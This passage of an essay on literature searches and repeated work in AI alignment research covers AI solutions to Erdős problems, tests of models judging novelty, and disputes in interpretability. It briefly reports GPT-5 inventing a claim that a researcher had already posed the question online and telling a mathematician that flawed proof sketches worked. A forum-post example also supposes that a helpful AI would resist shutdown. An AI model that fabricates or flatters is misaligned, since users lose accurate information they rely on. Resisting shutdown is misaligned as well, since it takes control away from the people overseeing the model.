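The best public record of such mistakes comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed unsolved problems across his papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. The listed problems have since become a popular test for language models.

Stating the claim correctly is hard. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that 63 of its solutions were technically correct, but that 50 of these solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Usually a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia had picked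 the wrong one. Searching for earlier solutions to a misread problem doesn't show whether the intended problem has been solved.

A search for candidate papers fails when the answer is somewhere unlikely. Erdős Problem 1043 asks whether a certain kind of region in the plane always has a shadow of length at most 2 on some straight line. Pommerenke settled it in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems, with most of the work in an earlier paper in German. Many readers overlooked the remark, including the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies led by OpenAI, GPT-5 found the remark and translated the German proofs.

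Recognizing that two claims match can require knowledge of the subject. Erdős's Problem 515 concerns an integral involving one class of functions. A 1984 paper proved something more general about another class, called subharmonic functions, but did not mention Erdős or his problem. To see the connection, a reader must know that taking the logarithm of the size of a function in the first class gives a function in the second. The reader must also check that the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows for points where the original function is zero, because the logarithm is infinite there. GPT-5 found the paper and helped the mathematicians confirm that its definition allowed for these points.

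Even after a correct match to earlier work, someone has to decide how much of the idea is still new. Aletheia gave the first known solution to Problem 652, but it follows immediately from published results, so an author and an expert could honestly disagree about whether it is a new result or an exercise.

### The October 2025 dispute

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying ChatGPT to search the literature when it found a published solution to Problem 339, which Erdős and a co-author had posed in a 100-page paper. About 700 later works cite that paper, so checking them all by hand would have taken a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. According to Scientific American, Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, to find solutions to nine more problems and partial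 solutions to eleven.

In his post about this, Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

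Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, understates what the model did by saying it simply scraped answers off the internet. An ordinary web search would probably not have connected Problem 515 with the paper on subharmonic functions. For someone trying to avoid rediscovery, finding ten problems that need no further work is more useful than solving one of them again.

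Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, also began posting searches that found nothing. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a result a "soft certificate" that a solution probably isn't in the published literature. Alignment researchers could do the same, so the next person with the same question knows which searches others have already tried.

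### How many "new" solutions were old

On Christmas morning 2025, a student, Kevin Barreto, posted a proof of Problem 333 and described it as the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Barreto described himself as "someone who has fallen for this twice now" and appealed for more careful literature searches.

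Ten days later, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had a solution to Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found precedents for supposedly new solutions, looked for one this time and found none. Tao noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs, and that in most previous cases an earlier solution had eventually turned up. For example, two separate AI efforts found the same counterexample for Problem 397, which then turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) repeats this identification.

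Tao also started a public wiki of AI contributions to the problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counted the wiki's entries. The table compares these entries with the two earlier efforts.

| Record | No earlier solution known | Earlier solution found afterwards | Published solution located by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 searches, October 2025 | none claimed | none | 10 |
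| Aletheia, December 2025 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Public wiki, data to 30 June 2026 | 57 | 24 | not stated |

The wiki also lists literature searches on 77 problems, but that figure includes searches that found no solution. If no problem appears in both of the wiki's first two columns, people found comparable earlier work for 24 of 81 problems, or about 30 per cent. The true share could be higher, because someone may yet find comparable earlier work for some of the other 57. The wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified results, and nobody recorded how many problems people tried.

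At one stage, Aletheia's team believed that nine of the solutions were new. That number fell to five because the team found earlier work in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones, so one more may have turned out to have a precedent. Feng and colleagues found checking the literature the longest and hardest part of the project. Proof-checking software couldn't help, since it confirms only that a proof is valid, not that it is new.

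The wiki is no longer updated, so there is no comparable count for the second half of 2026. In September, Epoch AI put Bloom's list at 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Even carefully checked lists of open problems contain some that are already solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), an October collection of open research problems, removed a group theory problem because the answer was already in print. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) says its survey of AI claims should not be treated as a definitive count of open problems solved.

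Some results seem to be new. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and nine leading mathematicians wrote comments on the proof. Precedents are more common for obscure problems. Feng and colleagues suggest that many of the solutions were too simple for a human author to publish separately, so they appear only as asides or special cases. They add that human mathematicians seldom repeat published results in this way. So the 30 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often alignment researchers repeat earlier work.

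### Answers without their sources

A model can also cause rediscovery by presenting an old result as new. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about codes, which are sets of strings of 0s and 1s that satisfy certain constraints. They asked how few constraints would exclude every string that represents a clique, a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another.

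GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments that a network of n points needs about n constraints. One included the false claim that one of the two researchers had already asked the question on a website and received that answer. After the researchers objected, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 constraints, rounded down, are needed. The researchers then showed that this many are enough. They were delighted, but then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound.

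When asked in a new session whether it knew anything about the question, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper. The researchers already knew of the paper by then, so this wasn't a blind test. But it suggests an easy precaution for anyone who gets an idea from a model, which is to ask for the idea's source in a new session.

Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". They read Aletheia's reasoning logs for the three solutions later found to have precedents, and saw no sign that it had taken them directly from the earlier papers. It could still have absorbed them in training. The organisers of First Proof, a series of tests for mathematical AI, avoid part of the problem by using questions whose solutions nobody has made public. In the October 2026 round, their referees also scored attribution separately from correctness.

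### Uncredited sources in machine-generated proposals

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for the same problem in machine-learning research proposals, which are closer to much alignment work than number theory is. They used an existing system that relies on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate and check proposals. The system searched Semantic Scholar for related papers, compared each proposal with the ten most similar papers, and discarded it if any matched. This check removed only about 1 per cent of proposals.

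Thirteen experts then examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on 12 language-processing topics that matched the experts' specialities. The other 14 were examples that two earlier projects had published to demonstrate their systems. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume that each document copied something and to look for the source. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant it borrowed a large part from two or three.

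Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors about every score of 4 or 5. These authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24 per cent). Including cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors, the total was 18 (36 per cent).

The experts were told to expect copying, which may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study also included no proposals written by people, so it doesn't show that models repeat earlier work more often than researchers do. It does show that a system's own novelty check can miss substantial overlap.

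One published example is a proposal to measure a language model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph". The method matched one in an existing paper, which called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. Expert reviewers in the earlier project had rated the proposal without noticing the match. They were judging how novel and feasible it seemed, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts were trying to find its source. A researcher checking her own idea should also ask a model to look for earlier work that the idea matches.

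Gupta and Pruthi next had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and tested whether software could catch them. Shown each copy beside its original, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89 per cent. When they had to find the original through Semantic Scholar, GPT-4o caught 68.5 per cent and Claude 51.3 per cent. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of a subset of 36.

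Finding the source was therefore harder for these 2024 models than recognising it, but recognition was unusually easy because each proposal disguised a single paper. The test also contained only copies, so a program that labelled every pair a match would have scored 100 per cent. The results don't show how often the models would wrongly call a new idea old.

### Asking for a verdict

Many systems simply prompt a model to judge whether an idea is novel. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how well six OpenAI and Anthropic models do this, using ICLR submissions. They selected highly rated papers that most reviewers had praised as original and poorly rated ones that most had criticised as unoriginal, leaving out any on which reviewers disagreed. They then removed the experimental results from the abstracts and asked each model whether the idea was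 novel enough for a leading conference.

The models scored between 61 and 81 out of 100 on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising novel and unoriginal ideas. Random guessing would score roughly 50 at best. The test cases were fairly easy, since the papers came from the top and bottom tenths of their subject areas.

Small changes in the prompt's wording made a large difference. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed a warning against giving credit for trivial contributions, GPT-5.4's score rose by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by about 7. In a separate test, the models had to choose the more novel of two ideas, and telling a model that conference reviewers had found one novel and the other not could change its answer on more than half of the pairs. Supplying five abstracts of related papers raised GPT-5.4's score on the first task by 6 points but made almost no difference to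 Opus 4.6's.

A computer science professor also compared 30 pairs of ideas, each with one from a human and one from an older language model, without knowing which was which. Sternlicht and colleagues had selected 25 of the pairs because their strongest model had judged them wrongly. The professor chose the human idea every time. This took about five hours, or ten minutes per pair, which is manageable for someone with a single idea to check.

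Other tests find that models are unreliable judges. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas that experts had already assessed. The models gave reasons much like the experts' but often reached different verdicts, so a sensible explanation can accompany a wrong verdict. In *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025), models gave papers the highest novelty score regardless of the experts' scores. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared a wide range of automated measures with 25,139 expert ratings and concluded that these measures do not yet capture scientific quality.

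Experts are an imperfect standard too. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) points out that how novel an idea seems depends on how well the assessor knows the surrounding research. Also, in most of these tests, the question is whether an idea is original enough to impress a reviewer. A researcher who wants to avoid rediscovery only needs to know whether anyone has already done the same work, and a model that is bad at judging originality might be better at checking that.

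A researcher can also check the answer "this has been done" more easily than the answer "this is new". Suppose 20 of 100 projects repeat earlier work, and a model correctly flags 10 of those but wrongly flags 8 of the 80 new ones. If it names a paper for each of the 18 it flags, the researchers can open those papers and find the 8 mistakes. The other 82 researchers are told their ideas are new, but 10 of them are repeating earlier work and have no paper to check. For these 82, the chance of a repeat has fallen only from 20 per cent to about 12. It is therefore better to ask a model for the closest earlier paper than for a verdict.

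### From theorems to arguments

An Erdős problem has a fixed statement anyone can paste into a search, and a mathematician can check whether an earlier theorem settles it. Even so, Aletheia misread most of the problems it solved correctly. Theoretical alignment papers with precise theorems should be about as easy to check as other mathematics. An experiment with probes resembles the proposals Gupta and Pruthi studied.

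Novelty is harder to check for conceptual forum posts. Suppose a post argues that an AI system trained to be helpful will resist shutdown, because it can't help anyone while it is switched off. An earlier post might reach the same conclusion from a different premise, or make the same argument about a narrower class of systems. Whether the new post repeats the earlier one depends on what the new post's author considers her contribution, which she may not have stated.

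Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, found GPT-5 useful for checking whether a definition or observation was already in the literature, but he described a related weakness in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. When he offered sketchy ideas for proofs, it tended to tell him that they worked and to supply details that turned out to be wrong when examined. Newer models may do this less. In mathematics, checking the details eventually exposes the mistake, but a loose comparison between two arguments can keep sounding right even when it is wrong.

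None of these tests used conceptual alignment posts, so we don't know how well models check the novelty of such posts. An author can make the task easier by writing down her conclusion, her premises and the kind of system she means, then asking a model for the closest earlier work on each. The results might show that her conclusion is old but one premise is new, which would help her more than a single verdict on the whole post.

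### Superposition and entanglement

Interpretability researchers call it "superposition" when a neural network represents more features than it has neurons. Some critics regard this as a new name for "entanglement", an older term for representations that mix several features. Suppose a researcher asks a language model whether the critics are right.

She first has to separate the claim that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features from the claim that the network mixes features because it has too few neurons to give each its own. She should describe each claim in ordinary language, because a search for the two words alone would also return a lot of quantum physics, which uses both.

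Two small networks show why the claims differ. In the first, two neurons represent whether a text is in French and whether it is about law. One neuron outputs French plus law, and the other outputs French minus law. The representation is entangled because both neurons respond to both features. But no information is lost, since half the sum of the outputs is exactly French and half their difference is exactly law.

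The second network has to fit three features into two neurons, which it can do by representing them as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, measuring along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½, and ignoring the negative values recovers the right answer. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the network looks the same as when no features are present, so the scheme works only because features rarely occur together.

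Research on entanglement is therefore a clear precedent for the first claim, and its methods for separating mixed features may be useful to her. It matches the second claim less closely than compressed sensing does, which is the study of how to recover many signals from fewer measurements when most of the signals are zero. Some authors may use "entanglement" broadly enough to cover both networks, so she would have to read their definitions, as the mathematicians did with "subharmonic".

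She would overlook the shortage of neurons if the model answered "yes, superposition is entanglement", and might skip decades of work on separating features if it answered "no". The wording of her question could also affect the answer. A current model was probably trained on online arguments about these two words, and may repeat those arguments without comparing the ideas. A fairer test would use two terms that mean the same thing but that nobody has yet connected in print.

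## The case for working first and reading later

Some researchers would delay the literature search, whether a person or a tool does it. They would have a newcomer choose a problem, attempt it, and read other people's answers after finding her own. Few of them oppose reading altogether. A common piece of advice in mechanistic interpretability is to spend at most a month on the basics, with at least a third of that time on code and experiments, and to learn the rest by doing research. This suits a field where a simple experiment on a small model takes minutes, because running it can be quicker than checking whether a paper already reports the result.

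### Reading that delays or discourages work

Searches tend to overrun. Someone who stops writing to look for a link, expecting to need five minutes, can easily lose two hours. Suppose she is writing a 20-hour post, and the earlier assumptions about how likely and how wasteful a repeat is still hold. If a five-minute search has a one-in-ten chance of finding any earlier work that exists, it saves an expected 17 minutes, which is well over the time it takes. If the search grows to two hours, it saves an expected 84 minutes, which is less than the time it takes, even if her chance of finding the work rises to one in two.

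Reading is also easier than thinking, so it is tempting whenever a problem gets hard. A writer who keeps checking whether her idea is new may want reassurance more than information. She may retreat to claims that are easy to defend, or drop the post because she assumes somebody has already said it. That can be a loss, because her colleagues may not have understood an idea that seems obvious to her. In the example of the 200-hour project, a 10-hour search had a net gain of 4 hours. If a good project is worth at least the 200 hours it takes, a 2 per cent chance that the search wrongly puts her off it would cancel that gain.

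The delay matters more to people who expect powerful AI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." He was explaining why safety researchers avoid writing papers, but the same reasoning applies to reading them.

However, urgency alone doesn't change whether a search is worthwhile. If every hour becomes ten times as valuable, that applies equally to the hours a search takes and the hours it saves. Urgency is a reason not to search only if it makes projects shorter, so that there is less work to save, or if a deadline falls before the search would save any time. Someone who believes she has two years left has good reason to avoid spending four months repeating a published result.

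The worry that searching the literature delays research was stronger when a search took ten hours. A language model needs a few minutes, and a researcher can set a time limit. The worry that searching discourages researchers has probably grown, because a model will readily list papers that resemble a researcher's idea. But skipping the search hurts readers. Posts by people who haven't read anything vary widely in quality, and many miss considerations that others have already raised. Readers with little time may give up on a forum before they reach the occasional original post.

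### Learning by deriving a result

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The researcher with 200 classifiers is an example. She could look up the simplest statistical correction, which divides her usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so that each classifier must pass at 0.025 per cent. By deriving it, she also learns that it works because the chance that at least one useless classifier passes can't exceed the sum of the 200 separate chances, which is 5 per cent. She can then see that the correction still works when the classifiers resemble one another, but is stricter than it needs to be, so she knows when to look for a better method.

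Students at one yeshiva, a Jewish religious school, celebrated when one of them rediscovered an earlier writer's argument, and the older the writer, the better. They took it as a sign that the student had really understood the ideas. This is a healthier response than embarrassment, but it requires someone who knows the old text well enough to recognise the argument.

Learning this way is slow. In the comments on *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), its author, who had spent ten years as an engineer, argued that learning from one's own mistakes is inefficient, and thought that going through suitable material would teach more about theoretical alignment work than years of hands-on engineering. A commenter had argued that software engineering lets people run experiments quickly and so makes it harder to be wrong. They were discussing engineering practice rather than proofs,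 but the disagreement is much the same. Practice teaches most where mistakes show up quickly, as they do in code, whereas a mistaken conceptual argument can go unnoticed for months.

The inequality already includes the value of learning in v, the share of a project's value that remains when it repeats existing work. On the 200-hour project, the 10-hour search is no longer worth the time once v exceeds 0.5, but the one-hour machine search is worth it until v exceeds about 0.92. A researcher who expects to learn a lot from repeating work therefore has a good reason to skip the long search, but almost never the short one. She can also derive a known result as an exercise and compare her answer with the published one, which might take two days instead of 200 hours.

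### Old content in a new form

Physics has the best examples of useful reformulation. Suppose ten bodies attract one another by gravity. In Newton's formulation, the force on each body has three components, so there are 30 components to calculate. Joseph-Louis Lagrange instead used a single function of all the positions. The rate at which it changes as a body moves in some direction gives the force in that direction. The function adds no information beyond the forces, and it began as a way to shorten calculations. But the idea of potential energy grew out of it, and modern physics is hard to imagine without that idea.

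William Rowan Hamilton went further in the 1830s. He assigned a number, called the action, to every path a system could take between two states, and showed that small changes to the actual path leave the action almost unchanged. For the systems it covered, this principle gave the same predictions as Newton's laws. A century later, physicists built quantum mechanics on Hamilton's version of mechanics.

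Such reformulations help because nobody sees all the consequences of what they know. A conclusion that takes fifty steps in one notation may take three in another, and people are much more likely to reach it in three. A forum author who explains an old idea in her own words might also make conclusions easier to reach, on a smaller scale. She can also contribute by noticing that an old idea bears on a current problem, even if she adds nothing to the idea.

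But Lagrange and Hamilton knew Newton's mechanics thoroughly. They could say exactly how their reformulations corresponded to his, so other physicists could move between them. Critics of interpretability research accept that reframing can be productive but deny that this justifies redundant work in isolation. They are thinking of cases like "superposition" and "entanglement", where they think separate vocabularies have kept two groups of researchers apart.

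Defenders reply that two groups often study one idea under different names, and that their different perspectives can be fruitful. The groups get this benefit when they read each other's work, because each can translate the other's terms and borrow what is useful. They lose it if neither knows that the other exists. A new framing can therefore be useful even when its author knows the old one, and adding a sentence such as "statisticians call this multiple testing" takes almost no effort.

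### Independent errors

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who won the Turing Award, warned in his talk *You and Your Research* that if you constantly read what others have done, "you will think the way they thought". He said that many creative people get a problem reasonably clear and then refuse to look at any answers until they have thought it through. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also observed that someone new to a problem sometimes solves it at once after others have worked on it for months. The two men shared an office at Bell Labs, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

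That reservation is an instance of a general rule about errors. Suppose ten researchers each estimate how far a new training method will reduce lying by language models. Their estimates are right on average, and each has the same variance σ², which is its average squared error. Let ρ be the correlation between any two researchers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To find the variance of the average of n estimates, add the n variances and the n(n − 1) terms for pairs of different researchers, then divide by n²:

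[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

For ten researchers, the variance of their average is 0.28σ² if ρ is 0.2 and 0.82σ² if ρ is 0.8. The second group is barely more reliable than one person, and adding people hardly helps because the variance can't fall below ρσ². Two researchers with uncorrelated errors, whose average has a variance of 0.5σ², would do better than a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. If reading the same few overviews makes everyone's errors more alike, the group can lose much of the benefit of its size.

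This is a good argument for independent judgements on open questions, but not for repeated proofs of a known theorem. Once others have checked a proof, hardly any uncertainty remains for a tenth proof to average away. A second proof is worth more if few people have checked the first, but looking for mistakes in the first usually takes less time than finding another. Repeated experiments do reduce uncertainty if someone combines the results. If one group reports on "belief readers" and another on "probes", and neither has heard of the other, it may be years before anyone combines their results.

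The formula also assumes that all the researchers are equally reliable, but reading should make each of them more accurate. Suppose it raises ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 and also reduces each person's variance. The group that has read the literature then does better if the variance of researchers who haven't is more than about 2.9 times as large (0.82/0.28), which means their typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large.

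Shared ignorance can even make people's errors more alike. If a crowd estimates the weight of an object and only a few experts know that it is hollow, nearly everyone will guess too high, and averaging the guesses won't correct the error. If ten alignment researchers have all missed the same statistics paper, they may all make the mistake it warns against.

A better arrangement would resemble bagging, a machine learning technique that trains many classifiers, each on a different random sample of the training data, and combines their outputs. The combination often beats a single complex model trained on all the data. In the usual version, each classifier sees about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, so if forum authors are like the classifiers, the comparison supports having them read different parts of a subject's literature rather than none of it.

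Friends and colleagues can also share errors without reading the same papers. Many safety researchers live, work and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and Transformer warns that this encourages groupthink and concentrates research in a few clusters. A researcher there might avoid the academic literature entirely and still absorb her housemates' assumptions. A paper from another field could be a more independent source for her than the people around her.

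In 2022 the company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month programme intended to produce independent researchers with "their own radically different agendas". It gave them a generalist mentor because specialists might pass on their own assumptions. The participants spent two weeks on the philosophy of science and the nature of the alignment problem, then ten weeks developing ideas and getting feedback. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, scored it 0 out of 5 on its original aim. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these did not differ radically from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an approach, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

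Shimi partly blamed recruitment, because he had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups and got applicants who were alike in many ways. He also came to think that "a sweeping tour of the state of the art" was among the necessary first steps. Participants did publish about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Refine is weak evidence about reading in general, because it had only five participants, some of whom already worked in alignment, and no comparison group. But it suggests that replacing specialist mentors with a generalist is not enough to produce radically different agendas.

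People disagree about how much variety the field needs. If ten independent approaches each had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if all ten succeeded or failed together. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* argued that, with limited resources and little time, five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, were probably enough. A MATS organiser replied that the programme did not endorse "maximizing originality". It taught literature reviews as part of a broad first look at the field, alongside deep technical work and exercises in originality, because the organisers believed that good original research needs all three.

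### Drafting first and searching before publication

A researcher can keep most of the benefits of working first by writing a draft, then searching the literature and revising the draft before publishing. The draft records what she thought before other people influenced her. The search lets her correct mistakes, adopt existing terms and say what is new.

On a long project, she should draft the idea before searching, but not the finished paper. Suppose she spends the first 5 hours of the 200-hour project writing down the problem, her best answer and how she would test it. A 10-hour search then saves an expected 13.65 hours instead of 14, a loss of about 21 minutes. Thinking first may even save time, because someone who has struggled with a problem should find it easier to recognise a solution in unfamiliar terms. If those 5 hours raised her chance of finding and recognising the earlier work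 from 50 to 55 per cent, the later search would save an expected 15 hours.

Writing the draft is most of the work on a two-day post, and a search before publication mainly benefits readers. Some authors publish first and add a note that they haven't checked the literature. This is better than false confidence, but readers may forget the note. In psychology experiments, people who were specifically warned that information might mislead them relied on it less after it was corrected, but they still relied on it to some extent.

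If the advocates of working first are right, a literature search should be most useful a few hours into a project, when the researcher has a definite claim and most of the work still lies ahead. A search before she has attempted the problem should help less, because she will recognise fewer of the papers she finds as relevant. Searching should also help more with a theorem or a method, which someone may already have worked out, than with a judgement about an open question. For such a judgement, she could read the evidence straight away and write down her own estimate before looking at anyone else's.

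## Documented cases of repeated work and what caused them

The best-documented disputes about repeated work in alignment concern interpretability, where forum-based researchers and academics study the same kinds of model with similar methods. In 2023, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote the survey *Toward Transparent AI* posted a critique accusing AI safety researchers in this area of reinventing, reframing or renaming several existing lines of research. Some of the replies are more informative than the accusations because they show whether a team already knew about the earlier work.

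### Superposition and entanglement

In the longest example, the critic treats "superposition" as a new name for "entanglement". The terms overlap only partly, as the earlier example of two small networks showed, and the history involves more than two names. In 1989 Thorpe used "distributed coding" to describe how a group of neurons can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entanglement" in 2012. In 2016 Arora and colleagues used "superposition" to describe how a language model's representation of a word combines the word's several meanings. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI called neurons that respond to several unrelated features "polysemantic", and also used "superposition".

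The 1989 work may be the closest of these precedents for the claim that a network mixes features because it has too few neurons, but the critic mentions it only in passing. A researcher who followed the critic's main advice to read about entanglement could still have missed it.

Olah and colleagues mentioned the entanglement literature once in 2020, without a citation. The critic accepts that they seem to have known this literature, and that a 2022 follow-up discussed related work much more thoroughly. A better search tool would therefore have made little difference to them, but their readers needed a comparison with the entanglement literature and didn't get a good one until 2022.

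One defender asked whether any older paper on entanglement had made the same points and run similar experiments. The critic didn't name one, and replied that the real harm was a line of research that caused confusion and redundant work. The critic also reported being confused and limited by the difference in terms. This is evidence of harm, but it comes from one person and doesn't include an estimate of the time lost.

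The critic added that research on entanglement had produced useful ways to build more interpretable models, whereas the safety community had not. Later in 2023, researchers at Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to separate the features mixed together in a larger one. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, describes the flurry of work that followed. Sparse autoencoders are mostly a tool for studying existing models, so they don't answer the critic's complaint about model design, but they do show that the separate line of research was productive. That research also had academic precedents, including 2018 work on sparse representations of language that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite.

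### Competing neurons and truth probes

The same 2022 line of work from Anthropic produced the softmax linear unit, which makes neurons in a layer compete so that each is more likely to represent a single feature. It applies an exponential function to each neuron's input, which exaggerates the differences, then multiplies the original input by that neuron's share of the layer's total. If two neurons receive 3 and 1, their shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, so their outputs are about 2.64 and 0.12, and the ratio between them rises from 3 to about 22.

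The critic pointed out that competition between neurons, known as lateral inhibition, was an old idea. AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, already used a form of it, dividing each neuron's output by a number that grew with its neighbours' activity. If two neurons have the same neighbours, it divides their outputs by the same number, so the ratio between them stays at 3 to 1. But the researchers applied the same principle in a way that had a different effect. A sentence about AlexNet would have shown readers which part was new, though it's unclear whether it would have saved the researchers any work.

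The critic's complaint about contrast-consistent search is mainly about its name. This 2022 method trains a classifier like the "belief reader", but without statements labelled as true or false. It uses pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". If the classifier gives the two statements probabilities p and q of being true, training tries to minimise

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

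The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the classifier from assigning 0.5 to everything, which would give a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero whether the classifier assigns 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so the method learns to separate the statements but still needs another way to determine which side is "true".

The critic thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name for the method, and that "self-supervised" described it better than "unsupervised" because someone has to supply the pairs. The critic called both objections nitpicks. The paper called its classifier a probe but, according to the critic, didn't engage with earlier research on probes, which included a 2021 method that also worked without supervision. The critic didn't claim that the earlier method used the same formula.

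Still, calling contrast-consistent search a probe would have helped readers. Its formula does not refer to truth, so any other property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair could satisfy it equally well. Researchers who work on probes already knew to worry about this kind of problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, in poorly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A reader who recognises the method as a probe knows to ask for a comparison that rules this out.

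### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A researcher who thinks she knows how a network performs a task needs a way to test her explanation. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed one in *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of forum posts from 2022. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a report on the method, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote that despite recent progress in the field, "there hasn't been much work on this question".

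Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and others at Stanford had been publishing work since 2020 on how well high-level models explain neural networks. They drew on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a more detailed one. The Stanford AI Lab's blog introduced their measure of how well a model does this. A reader who believed Chan and colleagues' sentence would have had little reason to look for this work.

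When a commenter on the 2023 critique suggested that this might be another rediscovery, a researcher at Redwood Research replied that the team had known the Stanford work well before writing the post and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. The main post did have a related-work section, which began with ablation, the practice of removing part of a network to see what changes.

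The omission matters because the two methods are similar. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that certain neurons store the sum of the first two. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces those neurons' activity with their activity from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If she is right, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12. The Stanford group calls this an interchange intervention, and tests an explanation by comparing the network's output with the output the explanation predicts.

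Causal scrubbing also replaces activity, but only in ways that shouldn't matter if her explanation is right. She could take the group's activity from a run on 0, 3 and 7, because the first two numbers also add up to 3. The network should still output 6.

This restriction lets some bad explanations pass. Suppose she claims instead that the group stores all three numbers separately. Causal scrubbing would then allow a replacement only from a run on the same three numbers, which changes nothing, so her explanation passes. The Stanford test would use the run on 4, 5 and 6, for which her explanation predicts 15. The network outputs 12, so the explanation fails.

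Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it can test a claim that only one of two routes through the network matters. If the same neurons feed two later parts of the network, it can change what one part receives without changing what the other receives. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared both methods with a third in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, and showed that each accepts some explanations that at least one of the others rejects.

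Even specialists who easily found the Stanford papers had difficulty working out how they related to Redwood's method, causal scrubbing. A commenter who was developing another method of the same kind first listed four differences between Redwood's method and Stanford's, and judged them all to be variations on one idea. After someone else replied that a newer Stanford paper had removed three of the four, the commenter decided that the remaining difference, the kind of replacement each method allows, was bigger than it had seemed.

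In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) later described causal scrubbing in terms of their own theory. This supports a close relationship between the two, but they did the same for sparse autoencoders and several other quite different methods, so it doesn't prove that Redwood repeated their work. This case is best classified as partial overlap with a missing citation. Redwood's team already knew the earlier work, so it probably lost little time.

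The critic also warned about one way researchers come up with explanations to test, which is to remove parts of a network until only those needed for a task remain. Engineers have long done something similar to make networks smaller, and in 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues showed that removing connections from an untrained, random network can leave one that performs a task. So if a small part of a network can do a task by itself, that is only weak evidence that it does the task in the full network. Researchers would have found reason for caution in the older literature, whether or not anyone had already invented causal scrubbing.

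### Questions shared with other fields

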